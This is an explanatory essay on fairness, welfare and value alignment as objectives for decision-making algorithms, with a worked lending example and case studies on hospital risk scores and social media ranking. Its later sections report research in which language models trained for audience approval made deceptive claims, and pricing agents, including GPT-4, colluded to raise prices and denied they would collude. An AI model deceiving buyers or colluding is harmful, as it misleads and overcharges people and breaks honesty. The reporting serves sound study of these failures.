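# Fairness, value alignment and social welfare as objectives for algorithms that learn to make decisions

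## How an algorithm learns decisions, and what accuracy leaves out

Banks, hospitals, schools, welfare offices and social media companies now use software to make many decisions about people, and much of that software has learned its rules from records of earlier cases. The engineers who train such a system pick one quantity and search for the rule that maximizes it. That quantity is usually something the operator wants, such as profit, clicks or the share of predictions that are correct. The people affected by the decisions want other things as well, and researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy try to include those things in the learning problem. They study them as fairness (how a system treats different groups), social welfare (what everyone gains and loses, taken together) and value alignment (whether a system acts on people's values or on a stand-in for them).

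### Predictions and decisions

A prediction is a guess about a fact, such as an 85 per cent chance that an applicant will repay a loan. To turn this prediction into a decision, which is the act of lending or refusing, the bank needs to know how much it values each outcome. That value is the *payoff*, the quantity the decision maker wants to maximise. A *decision rule* (many papers write "policy") maps what the bank knows about a case to an action. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines it as any function from a person's visible attributes, such as age and credit history, to one of two actions.

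The usefulness of a prediction for a decision depends on whether the action changes the predicted outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which a forecast cannot show. The paper divides the payoff from acting into two terms. The first is the action's direct effect, which depends on the outcome and so requires a prediction. The second is the effect of any change the action makes to the outcome, and estimating that change requires causal evidence.

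Most decisions about people depend partly on whether an action will change the outcome. A school that predicts which students will drop out still has to know whether extra advising keeps them in. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some sites using such early-warning scores saw clear gains in graduation, while other districts saw weak effects or none. It also describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool. The model's reported score for ranking patients by risk was above 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, yet an outside validation found that it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and flagged so many without it that staff came to distrust the alerts. That failure was partly due to inaccurate prediction, but accurate predictions can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling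 prophecies* describes medical forecasts that help bring about the poor outcomes they predict once doctors base treatment on them.

### Learning a rule from past cases

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three ways to automate a decision. Programmers can code a rule that people have already written. They can fit a model to past human judgements, as when a school wants a program to grade essays the way its teachers did. Or they can start from an outcome, such as repayment, and use data to find which facts about a person predict it and how much weight to give each. With the third method, an admissions committee that used to debate how much a grade or a hardship should count instead debates which outcome to predict, and has to express everything it cares about in that one number.

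The developer starts with past cases, each with its features (such as income and credit history) and the outcome that followed, and chooses a loss function, which scores how wrong a prediction was. For a yes-or-no outcome, a typical loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one (Kasy, 2024, *The Political Economy of AI*). A learning algorithm then searches a family of functions for one with a small average loss. A flexible enough function can reproduce the cases it learned from without predicting new ones well, so developers keep some cases back and judge the function on those.

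Kleinberg and colleagues followed these steps for hip and knee replacements among older Americans, which are worthwhile only for patients who live long enough to benefit. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims that predated the surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2 per cent of patients died between one and twelve months after the operation, compared with about 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

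The algorithm turns a prediction into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. In Kasy's formulation, the decision maker wants to maximise the average of h(X) × (Y − c), where h(X) is 1 for approve and 0 for refuse, Y is the outcome, and c is the level at which approval breaks even. Nobody knows Y in advance, so the best available rule uses the prediction instead and approves whenever it is at least c.

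A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its data include no outcomes for anyone it refused. Raji and colleagues give an example of this problem, known as "selective labels", from the courts. Once a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that defendant would have turned up for trial.

### One bank, two hundred applicants

A small lending example with invented applicants illustrates these terms. It follows the set-up in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), where the bank and the borrower both gain if a loan is repaid and lose if it isn't.

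The bank gains 1 if a borrower repays and loses 4 if the borrower defaults. Its expected payoff from an applicant who repays with probability p is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4. This is zero at p = 0.8, so the bank approves applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.8. A loss four times the gain is plausible. Liu and colleagues used this ratio in simulations on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a profit formula that sets interest against principal, which gives the same ratio for any loan at 25 per cent interest if defaulters repay nothing. At a ratio of 10, which Liu and colleagues also tried, the cutoff rises to about 0.91.

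An applicant's *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for them, is 1 if they repay a loan, −1 if they default and 0 if they are refused. If they repay with probability p, the loan's average utility is 2p − 1, so they are better off with it when p is above one half. Liu and colleagues used credit-score points, with 75 gained on repayment and 150 lost on default. On that scale, a loan benefits the applicant on average only when p is above two thirds, so the 1-to-1 ratio counts some risky loans as beneficial that the credit-score scale counts as harmful.

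Suppose the bank knows every applicant's p exactly. There are a hundred people in group A and a hundred in group B.

| Repayment chance p | People in A | People in B | Bank's payoff per loan (5p − 4) | Applicant's utility per loan (2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 40 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Only people at 0.95 and 0.85 are above the threshold, so the bank approves 40 + 30 = 70 people in A and 10 + 30 = 40 in B. It earns 40 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.25 = 37.5 from group A and 10 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.25 = 15 from group B, for a total of 52.5. The same loans are worth 40 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.7 = 57 to the applicants in A and 10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.7 = 30 to those in B, for a total of 87.

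Both groups face the same cutoff, which Corbett-Davies and Goel regard as a compelling form of equity in its own right. Their general formula gives the highest default risk a decision maker should accept. It takes the stakes for a good borrower (the gain from lending plus any loss from wrongly refusing) and divides them by the combined stakes for good and bad borrowers. With a gain of 1 from a good loan, a loss of 4 from a bad one and nothing for refusals, the highest acceptable default risk is 1/5, which is equivalent to a minimum repayment probability of 4/5. They allow in a footnote that a bank's best cutoff may differ from society's. In the example, the two differ over 90 people, those at 0.75 and 0.6, who would gain from a loan on which the bank expects to lose. Sixty of them are in group B.

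### Accuracy as a welfare function

If the bank had told its engineers to maximise accuracy instead, an approval would count as correct if the applicant would repay, and a refusal if the applicant would default. All 200 applicants are more likely than not to repay, so the most accurate rule approves everybody. On average it is right for 161.5 of the 200 applicants, compared with 125.5 under the profit-maximising rule, but it earns the bank 7.5 instead of 52.5. The applicants' total rises from 87 to 123.

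Approving an applicant who has probability p of repaying yields p correct predictions on average, and refusing yields 1 − p, so approval adds 2p − 1 correct predictions relative to refusal. This equals the applicant's expected utility if they gain 1 by repaying and lose 1 by defaulting. A bank that maximises accuracy would then also maximise its applicants' total utility, even if it thought of accuracy as a neutral technical target. If applicants lost 2 by defaulting instead of 1, the two quantities would no longer match.

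Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make the general point. A *social welfare function* is a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one number by which to rank outcomes, and the family they work with is a weighted average:

welfare = average over people of w(x) × u(x, y)

Here u is the utility of a person with features x and outcome y, and w is a weight that somebody has chosen. Accuracy is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the prediction matches the outcome and 0 when it does not. If u is that quantity and every w is 1, the two formulas are the same. So anyone who maximises accuracy has already taken the view that people benefit from correct predictions about themselves, that every correct prediction is worth the same, and that everyone has equal weight. Many readers will find equal weights fair enough, but it is harder to accept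 that every correct prediction is worth the same, since this treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad.

Rosenfeld and Xu then let the value of a correct prediction vary between users, and write v for its value to a given user. Suppose a model can be right about either 60 people who value a correct prediction at 1 each or 40 who value it at 3 each, but lacks the capacity for both. Maximising accuracy favours the 60, even though being right about the 40 would give a higher total v (120 rather than 60). A developer who knew each user's v could use ordinary weighted training, but only the users know it, and one who exaggerates may get better predictions at someone else's expense. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction to elicit the true values before training the classifier on them.

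### Efficiency, equity and the Pareto frontier

Welfare economics distinguishes *efficiency*, how much benefit a rule produces from the available resources, from *equity*, who receives that benefit. Profit maximisation gives the hundred applicants in group A an average of 0.57 each and those in group B 0.30. Whether that gap is objectionable is a question of equity, which we cannot answer by collecting more repayment data.

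An outcome lies on the *Pareto frontier* if any gain on one objective would mean a loss on another. Economists usually apply the idea person by person; for a designer comparing rules it is often handier to apply it to totals, such as the bank's profit and the applicants' gain. Four possible cutoffs give these results:

| Lowest p approved | Approved in A | Approved in B | Bank's payoff | Applicants' utility |
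|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 70 | 40 | 52.5 | 87 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 80 | 37.5 | 117 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 123 |

A cutoff of 0.95 is off the frontier, because lowering it to 0.85 makes both the bank and the applicants better off. The other cutoffs are all on the frontier. Lowering the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.75 costs the bank 15 and gives applicants 30, while lowering it from 0.75 to 0.60 costs the bank another 30 and gives applicants only 6. A bank that stops at 0.85 has chosen the point on the frontier that gives applicants no weight. Kasy suggests working backwards from policy choices in the same way, to the weights that would justify them, and treating those weights as a measure of whose interests have power.

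### Fairness, welfare and value alignment

A *societal objective* is any aim beyond the payoff that concerns the people affected. A fairness requirement can be that two groups must have similar outcomes in some respect, such as approval rates. Neither a high total benefit nor an accurate account of people's values guarantees this. A social welfare function can rank any two outcomes, including two that are equally fair, because it can account for both the size of the benefit and how it is distributed. With value alignment, we can question the utilities themselves by asking whether what a system measures and pursues is what people value.

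Fairness, value alignment and social welfare depend on one another more than their advocates sometimes admit. Refusing all 200 applicants would satisfy a fairness rule that requires equal approval rates. A welfare total is only as good as the utilities in it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, so a system that maximises clicks can score well and serve its users badly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates what people instruct, intend, desire and value, and each of these would give a different target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of people's values and argues that they should not themselves be the target. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that an artificial agent will pursue some goal or other, so designers cannot avoid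 the choice.

Rosenfeld and Xu want welfare to be the organising idea, alongside the established concerns of machine learning: whether training finds the best rule, whether the rule carries over to new cases, and how rich a family of rules the model can represent. They argue that fairness constraints can equalise benefits but cannot promote overall benefit, and that most alignment research, though motivated by users' welfare, still maximises a single reward. They add that people react to how a model is used. In their example, a school trains a model to predict which students a tutoring programme would help to pass an exit exam. Some of the students it picks may not turn up, others will compete to look qualified, and the model does not account for how much passing matters to each student.

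Rosenfeld and Xu consider the objection that learning and policy can stay separate, with engineers predicting as well as they can and someone else setting the cutoff. The lending example supports this objection, since all four cutoffs in the table use the same predictions and differ only in policy. But in that example, the bank knows every p and no applicant behaves differently when the cutoff moves. Rosenfeld and Xu base their case for building welfare into the learning itself on settings where conditions like these don't hold, and they grant that they may turn out to be wrong.

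Another objection is that adding up applicants' utilities to get 87 assumes that a unit of gain for one borrower equals a unit for another. Kasy notes that people's choices, the usual evidence for utility, do not allow such comparisons. Somebody also has to set the weights, a job Rosenfeld and Xu assign to a "social planner", who could be a company's management or a government. Kasy expects little from management because private companies primarily maximise profit, and argues for democratic control over the objective, above all by the people the decisions affect.

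## Choosing the outcome to optimise, and what happens when only the payoff counts

Whoever controls the objective still has to express it as something that appears in the records. Engineers call this the *target*, or label. Hospitals don't record how much care a patient needs, so they use bills. Website operators cannot tell whether a post was worth reading, so they count clicks. Anyone building or judging such a system should first ask what the target stands for, and then who is harmed when an algorithm maximises it.

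A target can do harm in two ways. It may be a *wrong measure* of what the decision maker wants, or it may measure that perfectly but leave out the effects on everyone else, which is an *ignored harm*. The bank in the lending example could make either mistake. If it trains for accuracy, it gives up most of its profit and will want to change the target as soon as it notices. Training for profit gets the bank exactly what it wants, but it then turns away 90 people who would have gained from a loan, and a better profit forecast would not help them.

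### Medical bills as a measure of need

American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to score each patient's risk. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and target of one widely used product, and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

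The software did not use race. It predicted a patient's total medical costs over the year, and Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at the cutoff for automatic selection, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in bills per year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to how doctors and Black patients deal with one another. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate the needs of Black patients, and an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would not have detected this.

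The best-known figure from this work is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap uses each patient's actual health in the year the score was meant to forecast, which no software could know in advance. For a more realistic estimate, they trained three new models on the hospital's own data and changed only the target:

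| Target | Top 3 per cent's share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the target nearly doubles the Black share, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The sickest patients account for less of the hospital's total spending than the most expensive ones. But on avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, the illness model comes within half a percentage point of the cost model. These programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, so the hospital would lose very little by switching to the illness model.

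Doctors' review did not correct the bias caused by the choice of target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent, without a fairness constraint or a new fitting method.

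This looks like the wrong measure, since the programme's stated purpose was to find people with complex needs. The case is slightly less clear-cut because saving money was also part of the purpose. A health system that cared only about its total bill could defend the original target. It would then be ignoring the harm caused by the gap in care, and the option of relabelling would give it no reason to close that gap. The number of illnesses is also a stand-in. It shows who is sick, but the health system has to assume that the programme would help the sickest patients most.

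### Clicks, and what readers say they want

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted *engagement*, meaning whether a user will reply, share, watch or linger. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten such reactions, in effect treating each one as a sign that the user wanted to see the post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 806 American users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

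People said they wanted the algorithm's picks only slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers), and they wanted its political picks less, by 0.18. The people who wrote the picked tweets sounded angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The picks also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (0.17). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they appear in chronological order.

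Whether engagement was the wrong measure depends on Twitter's goal. If the company wanted to show people what they value, engagement was a misleading measure when it came to politics. If it wanted people to spend time on the site, engagement was a good measure, though the company had not accounted for readers' annoyance.

Milli and colleagues also tried a different target, scoring each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the reader wanted more like it, was indifferent or did not want more. They built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so for each reader. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side, which readers evidently did not mind, stayed about as common.

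A better measure of what readers want still left out the people under attack. The researchers got further by using the presence of hostility to break ties between tweets that the reader scored equally. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. This second fix adds a societal objective, because it counts something that the reader's own answers do not contain.

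These results cover short-term reactions in one fortnight. Tweets for the new feed came from a pool of only about twenty, roughly half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, and the pool may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a national survey. Lasting harm is harder to establish. An experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect on hostility between the parties over periods of up to three months. In practice, platforms also collect clicks constantly but survey answers rarely, so they need a way to predict the answers from the clicks. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings of answers have a related problem, since a rating is also only a proxy for what someone values.

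### Winning over a simulated audience

Ranking lets the operator choose among posts people have already written, but a language model can write new ones, so training it for approval may change what it asserts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three competitive tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

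The audience consisted of 20 fictional people, all played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked a favourite. El and Zou turned these choices into training data by two methods:

- With *rejection fine-tuning*, they kept whichever message the majority preferred, together with the reasoning that the model had produced before it, and trained the model to produce more like it.
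- With *text feedback*, they did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, which might reveal what had made a pitch work.

To measure deception and other harms, they gave GPT-4o each message with its source text and asked it to flag problems, such as product claims that the description did not support. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description never mentioned. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgements and mostly agreed, but GPT-4o had missed four of the ten messages the reviewers considered harmful encouragement.

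El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These numbers need some unpacking. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, so "6.3 per cent more sales" means that the trained model won about 56.3 per cent of its contests. The harms are relative changes, some of them from a very low base. And the sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs. The 6.3 belongs to Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent; the 14.0 belongs to Llama after text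 feedback. Matching each gain with the harm from the same model, after text feedback, gives this:

| Model and task | Points won above 50 | Harm | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
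| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Harmful encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The evidence for the sales result is weak. GPT-4o judged every set of messages three times, and in two rounds it flagged 2.54 per cent of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. Qwen's jump in social media disinformation is much better supported, because all three rounds gave nearly the same figures. Llama, however, won more contests on social media while spreading less disinformation. Across both models and all five harms, El and Zou found an increase in nine of ten cases.

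They then repeated the experiments with a second audience, described to GPT-4o-mini by traits such as age, education and income instead of by life story. The trained models won at least as many contests on average as before. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19.3 and 18.0 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent. Some of the damage therefore depends on the audience the model is trained to please.

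Because their audience was simulated, El and Zou could isolate the effect of training by varying it alone and keeping the source texts fixed. They could also compare every claim with the facts given to the model. They had told the models to stay truthful, so instructions to lie cannot explain the false claims. The persuasive gains in the simulation also carried over to human participants, who chose the trained Llama's description as the one more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent).

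But those participants judged descriptions and bought nothing. The simulated customers had even less at stake, since they saw only the two messages and could not look anything up, return a disappointing product or stop trusting the seller. The model therefore faced no penalty for inventing details. Real customers might punish it, which is why El and Zou name training on real human feedback as a next step. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding approval alone can make a model less truthful, though it is weak evidence of how much deception an actual market would produce.

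A seller who wants the sale and never expects to see the customer again ignores the harm to a deceived buyer. For a seller who depends on repeat business, a single choice between two pitches is also the wrong measure of success, because it leaves out refunds, reputation and lawsuits. American consumer law bans deceptive sales practices, which pushes the first kind of seller towards the position of the second. El and Zou encountered a similar private rule when OpenAI refused to let them fine-tune one of its models on election material, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

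### High prices without an agreement

Pricing algorithms are the cleanest example of an ignored cost, because there is little doubt about what a shop wants from one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs that knew nothing about their market set prices against each other in a simulation, over and over, with no means of communicating. Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every action in every situation. The situation here was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices and two firms, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one of them:

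new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ controls how much future profit counts. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes chose a price at random, which it did less often over time.

To score the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared it with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, the firms' joint profit is as high as it can be. The *profit gain* is how far the firms got from the first to the second:

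profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The programs reached 70 to 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four.

High prices might just mean that the programs had learned badly. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival lowered its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Economists reserve the word *collusion* for this pattern, in which the prospect of retaliation keeps prices up. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future profit hardly counted, the profit gain fell to 16 per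 cent. A better measure of the firm's aim may therefore not solve the problem, because a firm ought to care about long-run profit, and the programs that gave it more weight did more harm to buyers.

Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting, and many economists doubted that firms would use anything so slow. Language models removed that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in almost the same market for 300 rounds. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. One version repeated the point about profit, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to a monopolist's.

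The models wrote plans between rounds, and some included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds, replaced the model's plan with such a warning and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by almost the same amount. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92, with a unit cost of 1.

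How much does this cost buyers? In the demand model that both teams used, customers choose between the two products or buy neither. If both firms charge p and there are 100 potential customers, the standard formula for the buyers' surplus (what their purchases are worth to them, less what they pay) is 25 × ln(1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25)). This gives:

| Price at both firms | Firms' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
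|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.79 (GPT-5.2's average) | 65.0 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

Raising the price from 1.47 to 1.79 earns the firms an extra 20.4 and costs the buyers 28.3. Most of the buyers' loss goes to the firms, but the remaining 7.9 is lost entirely, because some customers who would have bought at the lower price now go without.

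There is similar evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Collusion can also take forms other than high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations in which firms run by language models with a memory divided up a set of markets without communicating. It also describes a related effect in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

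Less is known about how well such collusion survives when firms use different systems. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues from a pricing model that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, since the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. Fish and colleagues told both firms' models to prefer earlier profit, and prices hardly moved (1.685 on average, against 1.689 without that instruction). This does not test a difference in patience between firms. In another experiment, they gave the two firms different versions of their instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the profit-focused model charged less than it did against a copy of itself. Together with the drop from 85 to 56 per cent between two firms and four, these results suggest that the danger is greatest in markets with few sellers using similar software.

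Competition law is of limited help because it mostly covers explicit agreements, and these firms have not made one. A shopkeeper may not even know there is a problem. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude, it replied that it would not.

### Telling a wrong measure from an ignored cost

An operator can test its choice of target by asking whether it would be happy with the result if the records captured the target without error and the algorithm maximised it completely. A hospital with a perfect cost forecast would still pass over sick patients with small bills, so if its aim is to treat the sick, it has chosen the wrong measure. A shop that wants long-run profit would be happy with software that maximises it, but its customers would object to the harm that the software ignores.

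When the operator's aim is vague or disputed, an easier test is to train the same model on several plausible targets for that aim, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare who gains and who loses. If the harm shrinks sharply under one target, changing the target may be enough. If it persists under every reasonable version of the aim, the aim probably doesn't include the people harmed. The comparison needs care, because a target can look better when the harm is just harder to see. Milli and colleagues' reader-chosen feed reduced total hostility, and only a breakdown by who was under attack showed which hostility remained.

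Repairs also differ in whether the operator would make them unprompted. The health software's manufacturer cooperated unpaid, and had good reason to, since the repair made its product better at its intended job. The two petrol stations would each lose money by making the repair. When the objective ignores harm to other people, somebody has to give those people a weight in it, impose a limit, or make the operator pay for the damage through taxes or liability. The same applies to agents trained to score points in games where some of the points come from harming other characters, because counting the points more accurately will not make the agents less harmful.

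Some systems mismeasure the payoff and also optimise nothing else, and it is best to fix the measure first. A trade-off weight sets how much payoff one unit of the societal objective is worth, which means little if the payoff is mismeasured. A hospital that kept cost as its target and added a bonus for selecting Black patients would raise their share of places, but within each group it would still choose the patients with the highest costs rather than the sickest.

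## Choosing a fairness requirement

Suppose the bank in the lending example wants profit and measures it correctly. It still approves 70 of the 100 applicants in group A and only 40 of the 100 in group B. Anyone who finds this unfair has to say which rates should be equal for the two groups, because a bank can't make all of them equal.

Hiding group membership from an algorithm does not guarantee that it is fair. The hospital software in the previous section never used race, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features often reveal a person's group. Researchers therefore look at how a decision rule treats each group in practice.

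### What each requirement equalises

In the formulas below, D is the decision (1 for approve), Y is the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and S is the score. "P(D = 1 given Y = 1)" means the share of applicants who are approved, among those who would repay. The percentages are for the bank's profit-maximising rule.

| Requirement | What must be equal in both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
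| Demographic parity | P(D = 1) | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) | 75.1% | 45.5% |
| Equal false positive rates | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) | 41.9% | 21.7% |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s), at every score s | 85% at s = 0.85 | 85% at s = 0.85 |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | 90.7% | 87.5% |

*Demographic parity* rests on the idea that the groups have an equal claim to the good in question, so any gap between them needs correcting, whatever its cause. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions, where an institution may want equal proportions or the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Demographic parity ignores Y, which is an advantage when the records of Y are biased. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could comply by choosing borrowers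 carefully in A and carelessly in B. They also object that a bank with perfect foresight, which lent to exactly the people who would repay, would break the rule because it would approve about 85 per cent of A and 77 per cent of B.

*Equal opportunity*, the alternative that Hardt and colleagues propose, compares only people who would succeed, such as borrowers who would repay. These people have done nothing to deserve a worse chance than their counterparts in another group, so the requirement suits loans, treatments and other benefits where the worst mistake is to turn away someone who would have succeeded. A bank that maximises profit violates it in the lending example, approving an expected 63.5 of the 84.5 repayers in A (75 per cent) but 35 of the 77 in B (45 per cent). Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2003 credit scores that Liu and colleagues later used. Even with a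 single cutoff for everybody, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than White or Asian ones. Hardt and colleagues also like the incentive that equal opportunity creates, because a bank that can't tell good borrowers from bad ones in a small group must lend more freely there, at its own expense, until it collects better data.

Requiring *equal false positive rates* makes more sense when a "positive" is a penalty than when it is a loan, since a bank's false positives are people who got a loan and defaulted. When a court's software flags defendants as high risk, a false positive is someone flagged who would not have reoffended. Such people should run the same risk of wrongful detention whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues' stricter rule, *equalized odds*, requires both equal false positive rates and equal opportunity.

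*Calibration* means that applicants who score 0.85 are as likely to repay in B as in A. It suits scores that a judge or doctor will read, because without it the reader has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. But a bank can easily satisfy it while treating people badly. Suppose the bank knew only each applicant's group. It would give everyone in A a score of 0.845 and everyone in B a score of 0.77, which are the groups' average repayment rates. With its cutoff of 0.8, it would approve all of A and none of B. *Predictive parity* applies the same idea to decisions instead of scores, requiring that approved applicants be equally likely to repay in both groups. The bank's actual scores are calibrated, but its approvals fail predictive parity because a larger share of A's approved applicants score 0.95.

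Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, distrusted group averages altogether, since a firm can hit the right average while choosing the wrong people. Their *individual fairness* compares pairs of people. For a yes-or-no decision it requires, for every pair x and y,

|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where d is a number from 0 to 1 for how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If an applicant at 0.85 and one at 0.75 are 0.4 apart, a bank that always approves the first must give the second at least a 60 per cent chance. The bank's sharp cutoff breaks this rule, and a lender who wanted to obey it would have to hold a lottery among people near the cutoff.

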